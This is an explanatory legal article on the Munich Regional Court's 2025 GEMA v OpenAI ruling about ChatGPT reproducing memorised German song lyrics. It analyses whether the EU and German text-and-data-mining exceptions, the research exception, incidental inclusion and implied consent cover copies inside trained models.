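# Why the text-and-data-mining exception failed OpenAI in the Munich GEMA lyrics case

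## The lawsuit and the law it turned on

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about song lyrics that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, could reproduce when users asked for them. GEMA, a collecting society that manages music rights for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) over nine German lyrics. The companies argued, among other things, that they needed no permission because EU and German law contain exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to obtain information such as patterns, trends and correlations. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA on copyright. It held that the general mining exception applies to AI training in principle but does not cover lyrics that a model has memorised.

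The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), omits the parties' names. Meese's case note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), identifies them. The ruling is not final. A case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

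### The parties, the lyrics and the models

The US defendant offered ChatGPT in Germany from the chatbot's launch on 30 November 2022. On 14 December 2023 the other defendant, a Dublin-based company in the same group, took over the service for users in the European Economic Area, while the US company offers the app for iPhones and iPads. The companies provide the chatbot and its models from servers at several European sites, one of them in Germany. LG München I applied German law because GEMA sought protection for German territory.

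The nine lyrics range from recent hits to children's songs. They are "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach; "36 Grad" by Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate and Ulf Leo Sommer; "Bochum" and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer; "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey; "Junge" by Jan Vetter; and "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" by Rolf Zuckowski. The court had no doubt that copyright protects all nine.

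GEMA's claim concerned two of the models behind the chatbot, 4 and 4o. OpenAI withdrew model 4 from the German service on 30 April 2025 and introduced model 5 on 7 August 2025, both before the hearing.

### From the first letter to the judgment

GEMA wrote to the OpenAI group's parent company on 19 December 2023 and pointed to a notice on its website that reserved its repertoire against mining. On 6 November 2024 its lawyers sent the defendants a formal warning letter demanding that they stop the alleged infringement, the usual step in Germany before a rightsholder goes to court. Late in 2024 GEMA signed special agreements with the lyricists and their publishers. The lyricists gave it the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI models and systems, including for training and in output. OpenAI argued that GEMA's contracts were invalid, but the court accepted that GEMA was entitled to sue.

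The court registered the suit in 2024, as the case number, 42 O 14139/24, shows. The defendants probably received it in late February 2025. GEMA had asked for interest on its legal costs from the date the suit became pending, which in German procedure is the date of service, and the court awarded interest from 26 February. The court issued secrecy orders on 25 June and 26 September 2025. GEMA applied to have the secrecy lifted, and complained that OpenAI treated information about its training data as a business secret. After guidance from the judges, GEMA adjusted its claims in September, and the oral hearing took place on 29 September. GEMA had also asked the court to stay the case and ask the Court of Justice of the EU how to interpret the EU rules, a step called a preliminary reference. The court decided the case itself, six weeks after the hearing.

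GEMA sued over the copies of lyrics that it said were in the models and over the lyrics that appeared in the chatbot's answers. It did not sue over the copies OpenAI made earlier, when it collected and converted texts into a training corpus, as the court noted at paragraph 200. GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing altered texts to them, but that claim failed.

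Both sides agreed that the nine lyrics were in the data on which OpenAI trained the models (paragraph 12 of the judgment). GEMA therefore did not have to prove this, which would have been difficult because outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial training corpus. The parties also agreed that part of the data came from web pages collected by automated programs, and that the models produce output that partly matches their training data, at least in individual cases.

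The parties also did not dispute how GEMA's lawyers had obtained their evidence. The lawyers put short questions to model 4 and to custom agents based on 4o, asking for a given song's lyrics, who wrote them, the chorus, and the first and second verses. They had switched off the agents' online search. The agents' instructions described them as experts who knew all song lyrics. The chatbot answered with altered versions of the lyrics. The parties disputed what these answers proved and whether the lyrics had reached the internet with the rightsholders' consent.

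### Training, memorisation and regurgitation

A language model is a large mathematical function that computes how likely each possible next word is in a given text. Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Developers first assemble the training corpus and convert it into machine-readable text. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each distinct token a whole number. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that comes to reflect the token's meaning and its relation to other tokens. During training, the model works through the corpus in passages, predicting each next token. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Developers later train the model on selected prompts with ideal answers,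 and on human ratings of competing answers for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness. When a user types a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Most of this adjustment captures general features of language, but it can also capture particular texts. A model has memorised a training text if a user can get it to produce the text, or a recognisable part of it, again. Regurgitation occurs when such a text appears in the model's output. Researchers suspect that repetition is the main cause of memorisation. If the same chorus stands on many web pages, for example, each copy pushes the parameters in the same direction, until the first words of the chorus make the following words very probable. Chatbots usually select tokens partly at random, so a memorised text may still come out with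 errors. Researchers have found no method that prevents regurgitation in every case. GEMA treated memorisation as a fact about the model and regurgitation as a fact about its output. OpenAI replied that researchers use the word memorisation only for a model's ability to generate text identical to its training data, which in its view is just regurgitation. The difference matters in law because, if a text exists only in an answer, there is no question of a copy inside the model.

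### A broad right and a closed list of exceptions

EU copyright law starts by granting broad exclusive rights, and the central one in this case is the right of reproduction, or the right to make copies. Article 2 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), known as the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors control over "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form", whether of all or part of a work. A directive requires member states to adapt their own laws, and Germany has this right in section 16 of its Copyright Act. German courts apply section 16 but must interpret it in line with the directive, so that "reproduction" has the same meaning throughout the EU.

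Reproduction has a wide meaning, and LG München I collected the main decisions on it at paragraphs 177 to 180. A copy need not be identical to the original, so digitising a printed work counts, as does storing music in a compressed format such as MP3 or showing a picture as a reduced preview image. Duration is also irrelevant, and the right can cover even fleeting fragments of a work in a satellite decoder's memory. German courts ask whether there is a physical fixation of the work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with a device.

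Copyright does not give authors control over the information in their works. Anyone may read a thousand song lyrics and count how often they rhyme "Herz" with "Schmerz". The analysis itself needs no licence when a computer does it either, but the computer normally has to copy the lyrics first, and the copying falls under the reproduction right. The mining exceptions exist because computer analysis normally requires this copying.

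Anyone who makes a copy without consent therefore needs an exception that covers it. Article 5 of the InfoSoc Directive lists exceptions, beginning with certain temporary copies. These must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, serve only to enable a network transmission or a lawful use, and have no independent economic significance. Member states may choose whether to adopt most of the other exceptions. Sganga, in *A new era for copyright exceptions*, describes the system as a "closed and exhaustive list". *Copyright in the EU*, another academic paper, criticises the system for lacking the flexibility that new technologies require.

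In the US, the fair-use doctrine allows a judge to excuse an unlicensed use after weighing factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work, even if no statute deals with that kind of use. A court in the EU has no such general power. It can interpret an existing exception generously, but it cannot add one for a new technology because it seems useful.

The OpenAI companies denied that the models contained copies of the lyrics. If the models did contain copies, the companies argued, the rightsholders had consented by putting the lyrics online without technical barriers, and the exceptions for mining and for insignificant incidental works applied. For the chatbot's answers, they also invoked the exceptions for quotation, for caricature, parody and pastiche, and for private copying. The mining exceptions are the most broadly relevant to AI training, and the parties' arguments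 about them depend closely on the exceptions' exact wording.

### The mining exceptions, element by element

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) added two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 4 is a general exception open to commercial users, and Article 3 is a more generous one for scientific research. Germany put them into sections 44b and 60d of its Copyright Act, which the German Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English as the *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965). Raue (2020), in *Die geplanten Text und Data Mining-Schranken (§§ 44b und 60d UrhG-E)*, judged the ministry's January 2020 draft of these sections successful but recommended bringing some passages closer to the directive.

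Article 2(2) of the 2019 Directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" used on digital text and data to obtain information, including but not limited to patterns, trends and correlations. Section 44b(1) is worded slightly more narrowly, as the automated analysis of one or more "digital or digitised works" to gather information, with the same three examples. Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence or limits what the person mining may later do with the information. The German Federal Government's account of the act that introduced the German sections calls mining a key technology for machine learning and artificial intelligence.

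Article 4(1) covers reproductions and extractions "for the purposes of text and data mining". Extraction, a term from database law, means taking out the contents of a database. Section 44b(2) permits a person to reproduce works "in order to carry out text and data mining". Both provisions tie the permission to the reason for the copy. Recital 8, one of the numbered explanations that precede the directive's articles, gives the example of copying that may occur when someone normalises data, which means converting them to a uniform format for analysis. German law also allows changes to a work that such copying requires for purely technical reasons. Neither Article 4 nor section 44b permits anyone to communicate works to the public, so the general mining exception cannot give a chatbot operator permission to make lyrics available to its users. The wording is less clear about copies inside a model,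 and the parties disagreed about whether such copies can serve mining at all.

The general exception applies only to works that the person mining them can lawfully access. Under recital 18, these include works available to the public online. For the research exception, recital 14 lists open-access policies, subscriptions and other contracts, as well as content freely available on the internet. Neither recital addresses works that a third party has put online without permission. This gap could have mattered in Munich. Meese writes that the nine lyrics were not freely available on the internet, or at least not with the rightsholders' consent, but that was GEMA's account. OpenAI asserted that all the lyrics had gone online with consent, and the court recorded at paragraph 218 that the question was in dispute.

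Under Article 4(2), the person mining may keep copies for as long as necessary for the purposes of mining. Section 44b(2) frames this limit as a duty to delete copies once they are no longer needed for mining. Neither text sets a fixed period, so how long copies may be kept depends on what still counts as mining. A developer that wants to analyse the same corpus again has a reason to keep it, but one that has finished its analysis must delete it unless another legal basis allows the copies to remain.

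A rightsholder can opt a work out of the general exception by reserving its use. For content that is publicly available online, Article 4(3) requires an express reservation "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Recital 18 counts metadata and a website's terms and conditions among those means. Section 44b(3) is worded more strictly, making a reservation for works available online effective only in a machine-readable format. After a valid opt-out, the exception no longer covers the work, and the basic rule that copying needs consent applies.

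Anyone may use the general exception, including companies that mine for profit. Article 3 is available only to research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as archives and publicly accessible libraries or museums. A research organisation's primary goal must be scientific research, or educational activities that also involve such research. It must also operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research or pursue a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. An organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and enjoys preferential access to its results. Recital 11 does, however, expressly allow research organisations to rely on private partners and their technical tools.

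Section 60d follows the same scheme but also admits individual researchers who pursue non-commercial purposes. Its rule on business influence covers a private enterprise with "a certain degree of influence", whereas the directive requires decisive influence. Both add the condition of preferential access. OpenAI invoked this section alongside section 44b and argued that its parent company was a non-profit that carried out scientific research. The section would have helped OpenAI considerably if it had applied, because rightsholders cannot opt out of the research exception. Article 7(1) of the directive also makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable, but not those that contradict Article 4.

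Research organisations may also keep their copies longer. Article 3(2) allows them to retain copies for scientific research, including the verification of results, if they store them with appropriate security. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the rule exists because other researchers can corroborate empirical findings only if the underlying data remain available. Section 60d(5) likewise lets research organisations keep copies for as long as they need them to do the research or check its quality.

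Authors receive nothing for copying under either exception. Recital 17 rules out compensation on the ground that harm to rightsholders is expected to be minimal, since the exception "is limited to entities carrying out scientific research". This reasoning fits Article 3 well but Article 4 poorly, because commercial users may rely on Article 4 too. GEMA, which licenses music, can therefore seek payment for its members only for copies that fall outside both exceptions.

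Article 7(2) of the 2019 Directive subjects both mining exceptions to the three-step test in Article 5(5) of the InfoSoc Directive. Under this test, which recital 6 of the 2019 Directive restates, exceptions may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Infopaq II* (2012), a note on an earlier Court of Justice decision about temporary copies, describes the test as setting the "outer boundaries" of all exceptions. Even a court that reads Article 4 broadly must therefore consider how the copying affects the market for the works and their rightsholders.

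## OpenAI's case that the exception covers every copy made in training

OpenAI mainly argued that its models contain no copies. As a fallback, it argued that the text-and-data-mining exceptions covered its uses "in any event", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. For this second argument, OpenAI assumed that training had left copies of the nine lyrics in models 4 and 4o, and it had to show that the law permits them.

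### From permitted training to permitted copies

OpenAI's argument, which LG München I summarises at paragraph 99, begins with what the EU legislature wanted. On 25 April 2018, about a year before the European Parliament and the Council adopted the 2019 Directive, the European Commission published the policy paper "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". OpenAI cited the paper as evidence that the legislature knew developers were training AI models on massive amounts of data. In OpenAI's view, this use of data was even a reason for introducing the mining exception.

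OpenAI's description of training also closely fits the legal definition of mining. The company told the court that a model's parameters reflect relations and patterns among all the tokens in the training data, which is the kind of information listed in the definition.

OpenAI concluded from this that the exception must cover every copy that training produces, including one in the finished model. It argued that the legislature clearly wanted to permit training and did not limit the permission to assembling the corpus. OpenAI added that a narrower reading would defeat the purpose expressed in recital 18, which mentions the development of new applications or technologies.

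OpenAI strengthened this argument by telling the court that developers cannot completely prevent a model from generating training texts. They cannot reverse training, it said, and no known method makes a model unlearn a particular text. If the law permits training but prohibits this by-product, a developer can start by copying works lawfully and still end up infringing copyright. It may not know which texts the model has memorised until someone extracts them. An exception that left developers with that risk would be of little use to anyone training a large model. The court accepted this consequence at paragraph 209, where it said that the exception does not cover training on protected works if the state of the art cannot prevent memorisation.

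GEMA disputed that OpenAI had no way to avoid memorisation. It estimated that memorisation affects at least 1% of training data, and argued that OpenAI could remove duplicate texts from its corpus effectively or buy licences. GEMA made these points in the dispute over whether an injunction would be proportionate, but they also bear on the exception. Even if developers cannot eliminate memorisation altogether, they may be able to prevent it for a popular song that appears on hundreds of websites.

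The evidence about the legislature's intentions also proves less than OpenAI needed. Legislators who knew in 2018 that developers trained models on large amounts of data did not necessarily know that a model could retain whole texts. The court agreed with OpenAI that the exception applies to training, but did not accept that it therefore covers memorised lyrics. Recital 18 is similarly limited because it describes what people use mining for and does not address which copies they may keep.

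OpenAI also compared training with reading. Copyright does not restrict the enjoyment of a work, so a person needs no licence to read a lyric or learn it by heart, and OpenAI argued that a program analysing the information in a lyric does something comparable. The comparison supports the freedom to analyse works, which the court also accepted, but it helps less once a copy exists. A fan who knows "Atemlos" by heart has made no copy in the legal sense, but writing the words in a notebook makes one and needs an exception. OpenAI's fallback argument assumes that the model contains a copy, so the comparison supports the company's main position more than its reading of Article 4.

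Section 44b requires copies to be deleted once they are no longer needed for mining. Finally, OpenAI argued that it met this duty because any copies in a model last only as long as the model operates. But the developer decides how long that is, largely for commercial reasons. The analysis of the corpus ends when training ends, and the model may then answer users' questions for years. OpenAI's argument therefore works only if running the chatbot still counts as mining. GEMA replied that the copies serve no further data analysis and that section 44b cannot justify a permanent copy in any case.

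### Scholars who read the exception broadly

Some copyright scholars share OpenAI's view that the law should not restrict training. Frosio (2025), in *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a two-part essay for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, criticises the Munich court for treating different technical stages as one act of copying. When developers collect and tokenise texts, they make ordinary copies on disks. The training program then makes short-lived copies in memory and overwrites them as it proceeds. Training leaves behind a file of parameters that nobody can read as text. In Frosio's account, copyright becomes relevant again when a user's prompt produces a text too close to a protected work.

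Frosio would place the technical copies made for crawling, indexing, mining and training either outside the reproduction right or within the existing exceptions for temporary copies and mining, provided they form part of an analysis that does not substitute for the works. In the second part of the essay on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, he proposes that courts order specific safeguards, such as filters, the removal of duplicates from training data and the deletion of identified texts from models. Authors would receive money through levies or collective licences on large generative services whose outputs compete with human works. These payments would address the objection that a broad exception leaves authors with nothing, but they would require new legislation or licensing arrangements.

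Frosio's case is partly economic. He cites European Commission figures for 2023 that put venture capital investment in AI at about $8 billion in the EU, $68 billion in the US and $15 billion in China. He fears that a duty to license training data would widen the gap and favour the few companies that can afford large licensing deals. The figures show that Europe is behind, but they don't establish that copyright law is the cause or help a court interpret Article 4.

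Frosio's reasoning supports permitting training more strongly than it supports permitting memorised lyrics, because it concerns intermediate copies, and a chorus that users can obtain from a finished model is not obviously intermediate. He accepts that memorised texts are an exception to his claim that nobody can recover works from parameters, and that a model substitutes for the originals if it systematically produces full lyrics in response to everyday prompts. He does not think the evidence in Munich showed this, because GEMA's lawyers had questioned their lyrics-expert agents repeatedly. Yet he reports that model 4 sometimes produced long stretches of lyrics after very simple questions.

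He also describes memorisation as a bug that engineers try to remove. A reader replied under the essay that a provider should answer for a feature that demonstrably exists in its model, whether or not the provider intended it. The reply is strong on whether a copy exists, because copyright infringement does not generally depend on intention. But an exception for copies made "for the purposes of" mining depends partly on why the copy was made. Calling memorisation a bug may even hurt OpenAI here, since a company that makes a copy by accident has difficulty explaining what purpose it serves.

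Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at the University of Sussex, has long disagreed with the claim that the exception was never meant for AI training. In TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, he predicts that lawyers will cite the court's treatment of the exception for years. He is less sympathetic to OpenAI on whether copies exist, and finds it useful that the court applied the ordinary reproduction right to models. Guadamuz is also the corresponding author of *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), an article about *Like Company v Google*, a case brought by a Hungarian publisher. Google funded the article, which is relevant to judging its independence.

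An opinion in the same case favours developers on one important point. Advocates General advise the judges of the Court of Justice of the EU before they decide a case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) concluded that the three-step test does not require a different interpretation of the mining exception when developers train language models. He found no conflict with the normal exploitation of the works and no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. The opinion does not bind the judges. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he also advised them to reject the questions about training as inadmissible, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles.

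The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright academics, warned in the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* that a rash decision in that case could push Europe towards a licensing economy. Multinationals, mainly from outside Europe, would then offer AI as a service, while the problems of creators' consent and the distribution of revenue would remain unsolved. This is a reason for caution about mandatory licensing, but it does not support OpenAI's claim that Article 4 covers a text retained in a model.

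### What OpenAI said after the ruling

On the day of the judgment, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* that it disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps. It stressed that the decision was "for a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people, businesses and developers in Germany who use its technology. It also said that it respected creators' rights and was having productive conversations with many organisations.

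After deciding to appeal, OpenAI changed its tone. Preiss and Hersey (2025), in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*, reported on 12 December that OpenAI, in early indications of its grounds, emphasised the ruling's significant impact on the company, Germany and the EU. This is compatible with its earlier position, because an order about nine lyrics can rest on a principle that affects every large model. During the trial, OpenAI had already warned that an order of uncertain scope might force it to consider withdrawing its service from Germany.

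Preiss and Hersey expect the appeal to focus on whether memorisation inside a model counts as reproduction. If the appeal court accepts OpenAI's main position, that the models contain no copies, it will not need to decide whether the mining exception covers such copies. If it finds that the models do contain copies, OpenAI will again depend on its broad reading of Article 4 or another defence.

### The research exception and the non-profit parent

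OpenAI argued that the research exception in section 60d applied to it because its parent company was a non-profit. GEMA replied that a company pursues a commercial purpose when it does research to develop and market products.

OpenAI argued that the non-commercial condition in the current version of section 60d applies to the organisation as a whole, not to each act of mining, and does not rule out all commercial activity. It pointed out that an earlier version had been stricter about commercial purposes. The group did scientific research under a non-profit parent, so OpenAI considered the whole group a research organisation, including the two subsidiaries that GEMA had sued, even though some subsidiaries pursued commercial aims.

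The court agreed that commercial activity no longer automatically excludes an organisation from the exception (paragraphs 212 and 213), but held that an organisation with commercial purposes must still reinvest all its profits in research or have a recognised public-interest mission. OpenAI did not claim to meet either condition, so the defence failed.

That made the decision easy, but the court did not separately discuss OpenAI's central point, that a non-profit parent can pass its status on to commercial subsidiaries. If a parent could do this, a group might place a charity at the top and then mine works for a commercial product without respecting opt-outs. That would be hard to reconcile with the separate rules for commercial users in Article 4.

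The exception has helped LAION, a non-profit association that publishes datasets for AI training. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* explains that the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed photographer Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION on the basis of the research exception. The law firm Freshfields describes the Hamburg Higher Regional Court's later decision in the case as a "balanced" interpretation of the mining exception and calls the Munich position controversial. The contrast with Munich is limited, since LAION had copied a photograph while building a dataset, and neither Hamburg court had to decide about a copy inside a trained model.

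### The lyrics as incidental material

Section 57 of the German Copyright Act permits copying a work that is merely an insignificant accessory to the actual subject of the copying, such as a poster that happens to appear in a photograph of a street. OpenAI argued that the nine lyrics were likewise incidental and dispensable compared with the entire training dataset. Much of the data came from Common Crawl, an organisation that collects web pages on a large scale. OpenAI said Common Crawl's main aim had been to gather the most comprehensive data possible, not copyrighted content in particular.

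The court rejected OpenAI's section 57 argument at paragraphs 214 and 215. It interpreted the section as requiring a main work to which the other work is an accessory, and OpenAI had not explained why the whole dataset should count as a work. The aim of collecting as much data as possible did not make the dataset a work.

This reasoning is open to question because Section 57 is based on Article 5(3)(i) of the InfoSoc Directive, which covers the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material" and does not expressly require that material to be a work. But a more generous interpretation would probably not have saved OpenAI, because its argument concerned the lyrics' place in the dataset, while GEMA had sued over copies in the models. A song that users can request by title is also hard to compare with a poster in the background of a photograph.

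### Consent by putting lyrics online

OpenAI's remaining defence was that the rightsholders had consented to customary internet uses of the lyrics by putting them online without technical barriers. It said that since 2018 these uses had included using collected web data to develop large language models.

German law recognises such implied consent. The Federal Court of Justice first set out the principle clearly in a 2010 case about the preview images that search engines display. A person who makes a work freely available online without restrictions must expect customary uses, and a court judges what that conduct means from the viewpoint of an objective recipient.

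For its defence, OpenAI had to prove its disputed claim that the lyrics had gone online with consent. It argued that GEMA, as exclusive licensee, should find out how the lyrics had reached the internet and could not just deny knowledge. The court held that GEMA had in any case said enough by stating that it had granted no licences for online use of the lyrics and by submitting screenshots showing that most of the websites OpenAI named carried reservations against mining.

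The court also held, at paragraph 219, that rightsholders did not have to expect AI training as a customary use. GEMA had argued that neither the public nor rightsholders knew about such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The court reasoned that copies inside a model were even less predictable, because the developers themselves did not want them. OpenAI had called the regurgitation of training data a "rare bug" that it was continually working to fix, so it could hardly argue that rightsholders had consented to such copies by publishing their lyrics. The court added that, unlike preview images, copies in a model may no longer be traceable to their rightsholders.

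The court's final reason for rejecting implied consent was that it would undermine section 44b. The legislature had permitted copies only for mining, and inferring general consent from publication would allow copies that go beyond that. This reason does not depend on what rightsholders knew in 2018 or 2022, so it applies equally to lyrics that someone puts online today knowing about AI training.

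## The case that the exception never covered generative AI training

OpenAI's argument assumes that training a language model is a kind of mining, which some German scholars and the organisations that represent authors dispute. They argue that Article 4 never applied to generative AI, so developers need permission to copy protected works at every stage, from the first download to the finished model. If they are right, it does not matter whether a memorised lyric still serves mining.

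GEMA raised this view in Munich but did not depend on it. According to LG München I's summary of its pleading (paragraph 55), GEMA doubted that section 44b applies to models at all and argued that, in any event, it does not cover memorised training data. The narrower argument was enough for GEMA's claim. Accepting the wider one would have made most unlicensed commercial training on protected works in Germany unlawful.

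Tim Dornis and Sebastian Stober make the wider argument in most detail in their 2024 study, *Urheberrecht und Training generativer KI-Modelle*. Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, wrote the legal part, and Stober, a professor of artificial intelligence in Magdeburg, wrote the technical part. The Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of 45 organisations that speaks for about 140,000 authors and performers, commissioned the study. Dornis and Stober give their own views, but those authors and performers would gain from the study's conclusion.

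Most legal scholars disagree and apply the exception to training, according to Stieper's *Die Verwendung von Bibliotheksbeständen für das Training generativer KI*, an article that grew out of a legal opinion for the German Library Association. Stieper says the German federal government and the regional courts in Hamburg and Munich do the same. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court expressly left the question open.

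### Expression and information

Dornis and Stober begin by distinguishing the information in a work, which they call semantic, from the author's expression of it, which they call syntactic. Copyright protects only the expression, and mining, in their account, collects only the information. Their example is the statistical study of court decisions. Researchers look for hidden tendencies in each decision's date, judges, parties and outcome, and the judges' prose style is irrelevant to that work.

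Dornis and Stober argue that generative training does not make this separation, because a model cannot distinguish protected from unprotected content and its parameters adjust to both. The mechanics of training support their argument. Training favours a lyric's actual next word over other words with the same meaning, so the parameters come to reflect style and wording as well as facts. Dornis and Stober also cite the American scholar Mark Lemley, who has advised the defence of the AI company Stability AI. Lemley and his co-author Bryan Casey distinguish narrow mining systems from newer, more sophisticated ones.

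Dornis and Stober also argue that mining and generative AI differ in purpose. Mining reveals something about a body of texts, while a generative model recombines what it has extracted into new products. They also reject the comparison between training and human reading, which OpenAI later used in Munich. They write that human memory is usually too incomplete and fleeting to serve as a source of further copies, while a computer can store whole works permanently and reuse them repeatedly.

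Stieper replies that the legal definition of mining does not distinguish between semantic and syntactic information. Literary scholars mine texts for syntactic relations, for instance to attribute an anonymous text to an author. In text, the "patterns" and "correlations" that the definition mentions are mostly syntactic. This reply is hard to answer because authorship attribution is ordinary text mining and depends on the features that Dornis and Stober would exclude. The exception also permits people to copy whole works, including their expression, so processing expression cannot by itself put software outside the exception.

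The German wording gives opponents of the exception one argument. Section 44b refers to gaining information from the works, and a generative model uses patterns to write something new rather than listing them for its user. Stieper answers that the directive's German text is looser, since it covers any technique "with whose help" people gain information. In his view, this can include what they learn from a model's output. Philipp Hacker argues more simply in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that training generates information directly, because the model's mathematical structure encodes it. Hacker's answer is more natural, because the parameters hold the patterns whether or not anyone reads them.

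Dornis and Stober have a stronger point about expression that stays in the model. Stieper himself considers extracting information free only as long as nobody reproduces the text's protected structure. But that qualification applies only to texts a model has memorised, so it supports GEMA's narrower argument more than it supports the claim that Article 4 excludes generative training altogether.

### What the legislature knew in 2019

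The European Parliament and the Council adopted the directive on 17 April 2019, more than three and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. Dornis and Stober (2024) argue in an English summary of their study, *Copyright law & training of generative AI*, that the legislators foresaw neither models that produce creative work nor the economic disruption they would cause. They call the directive a relic of the AI Stone Age in a heading of the full study. Hacker thinks the exception does apply to training but accepts that the legislators probably did not specifically consider transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, although these had existed since 2017.

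German courts once determined the purpose of a copyright exception only from the circumstances its drafters knew, so new technology could not widen the exception. Stieper cites a 1955 Federal Court of Justice decision for this approach and explains that courts now ask what purpose a provision serves under present conditions. Recital 18 refers to new applications and technologies, which fits poorly with an exception limited to the techniques of 2019.

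Stieper also relies on the explanatory memorandum to the German act that implemented the directive. Its drafters described machine learning as a basic technology of artificial intelligence and expressly named it as a relevant use of the mining exceptions. This shows that the German legislature had AI in mind, but not necessarily generative AI, because machine learning also includes programs that filter spam or detect tumours in scans, which produce nothing that competes with a song. A German memorandum also cannot determine what a term in an EU directive means.

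The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is better evidence. According to recital 105, developers of large generative models need vast amounts of text, images and other data, and may use mining techniques extensively to retrieve and analyse it. The act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. Stieper argues that this duty would be unnecessary if Article 4 did not cover training.

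Dornis and Stober consider it hardly conceivable that the drafters of the AI Act clearly intended to extend the 2019 exception retroactively, since nobody had properly debated the technology. They may be right about the debate, but a court would need a strong reason to accept their reading, because it implies that the EU legislature required developers of generative models to respect opt-outs from an exception that never applied to them.

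### The three-step test

Even if training counts as mining, the exception must satisfy the three-step test, which originated in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. A use that fails any step fails the test. The second step, on normal exploitation, protects the ways rightsholders ordinarily earn money from a work. The third, on unreasonable prejudice, lets a court weigh competing interests. On the usual understanding, paying rightsholders can make harm reasonable at the third step but cannot resolve a conflict with normal exploitation.

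Dornis and Stober argue that generative training conflicts with the normal exploitation of works because it comprehensively extracts the expression that copyright reserves to rightsholders. They call the violation incurable. They also expect AI output to displace much human work, especially in news, entertainment and everyday products.

*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), an article on the *Like Company v Google* case, also presents the exception as incompatible with the test for generative uses, and notes that AI output can serve as a functional substitute for the original works. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, has cited the test as a reason to doubt that the exceptions apply to generative AI. In *Generative AI & Copyright* (2026), the collecting society Sacem Luxembourg complains of "unfair substitution" as AI-generated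 content increasingly competes with authors' works.

But the test refers to the exploitation of a particular work. A chatbot that supplies the words of "Über den Wolken" serves the same purpose as a licensed lyrics website and takes away part of the market for that lyric. If it instead writes a new song about flying, it competes with Reinhard Mey much as another songwriter would, and copyright has never protected him from that. Dornis and Stober need this kind of competition to count under the test as well, because most training does not lead to a copy of any particular work. Their evidence of displacement is also a forecast, not a measurement of lost income.

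GEMA told the court that the opt-out turns an exclusive right into a right to object. It argued that authors can object only if they learn of the planned use, and that AI companies do not inform them before or after training (paragraph 56 of the judgment). Supporters of the exception can reply that the opt-out lets rightsholders keep the market for training licences to themselves. If authors typically learn of the use too late, however, the opt-out does little to protect the normal exploitation of their works.

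Advocate General Szpunar has given the most authoritative reply so far, concluding that the test does not change how Article 4 is read. This is a setback for Dornis and Stober, though not a final one, since he warned that some of his views on training were provisional. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues more narrowly that courts must apply the test case by case. Under that approach, a court could accept training in general and still use the test against a model that supplies complete lyrics.

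### Licences or a statutory payment

If Article 4 does not cover training, developers need consent from rightsholders, who can charge for it. Creators' organisations generally want licensing, often through collecting societies. Sacem Luxembourg calls collective management an efficient and balanced framework for AI licences. Dornis and Stober also want fair compensation. They reject the warning that too much protection will stifle innovation, and compare copyright with labour and environmental standards, which European lawmakers have defended strictly.

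However, licensing may not reach most authors. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a digital policy organisation, argues that no licensing market can cover most of the content on which developers train models. Existing licences are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. Bargaining power is a related problem. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the central market premise of Szpunar's opinion, that publishers can bargain, because no competition authority has found this to be so.

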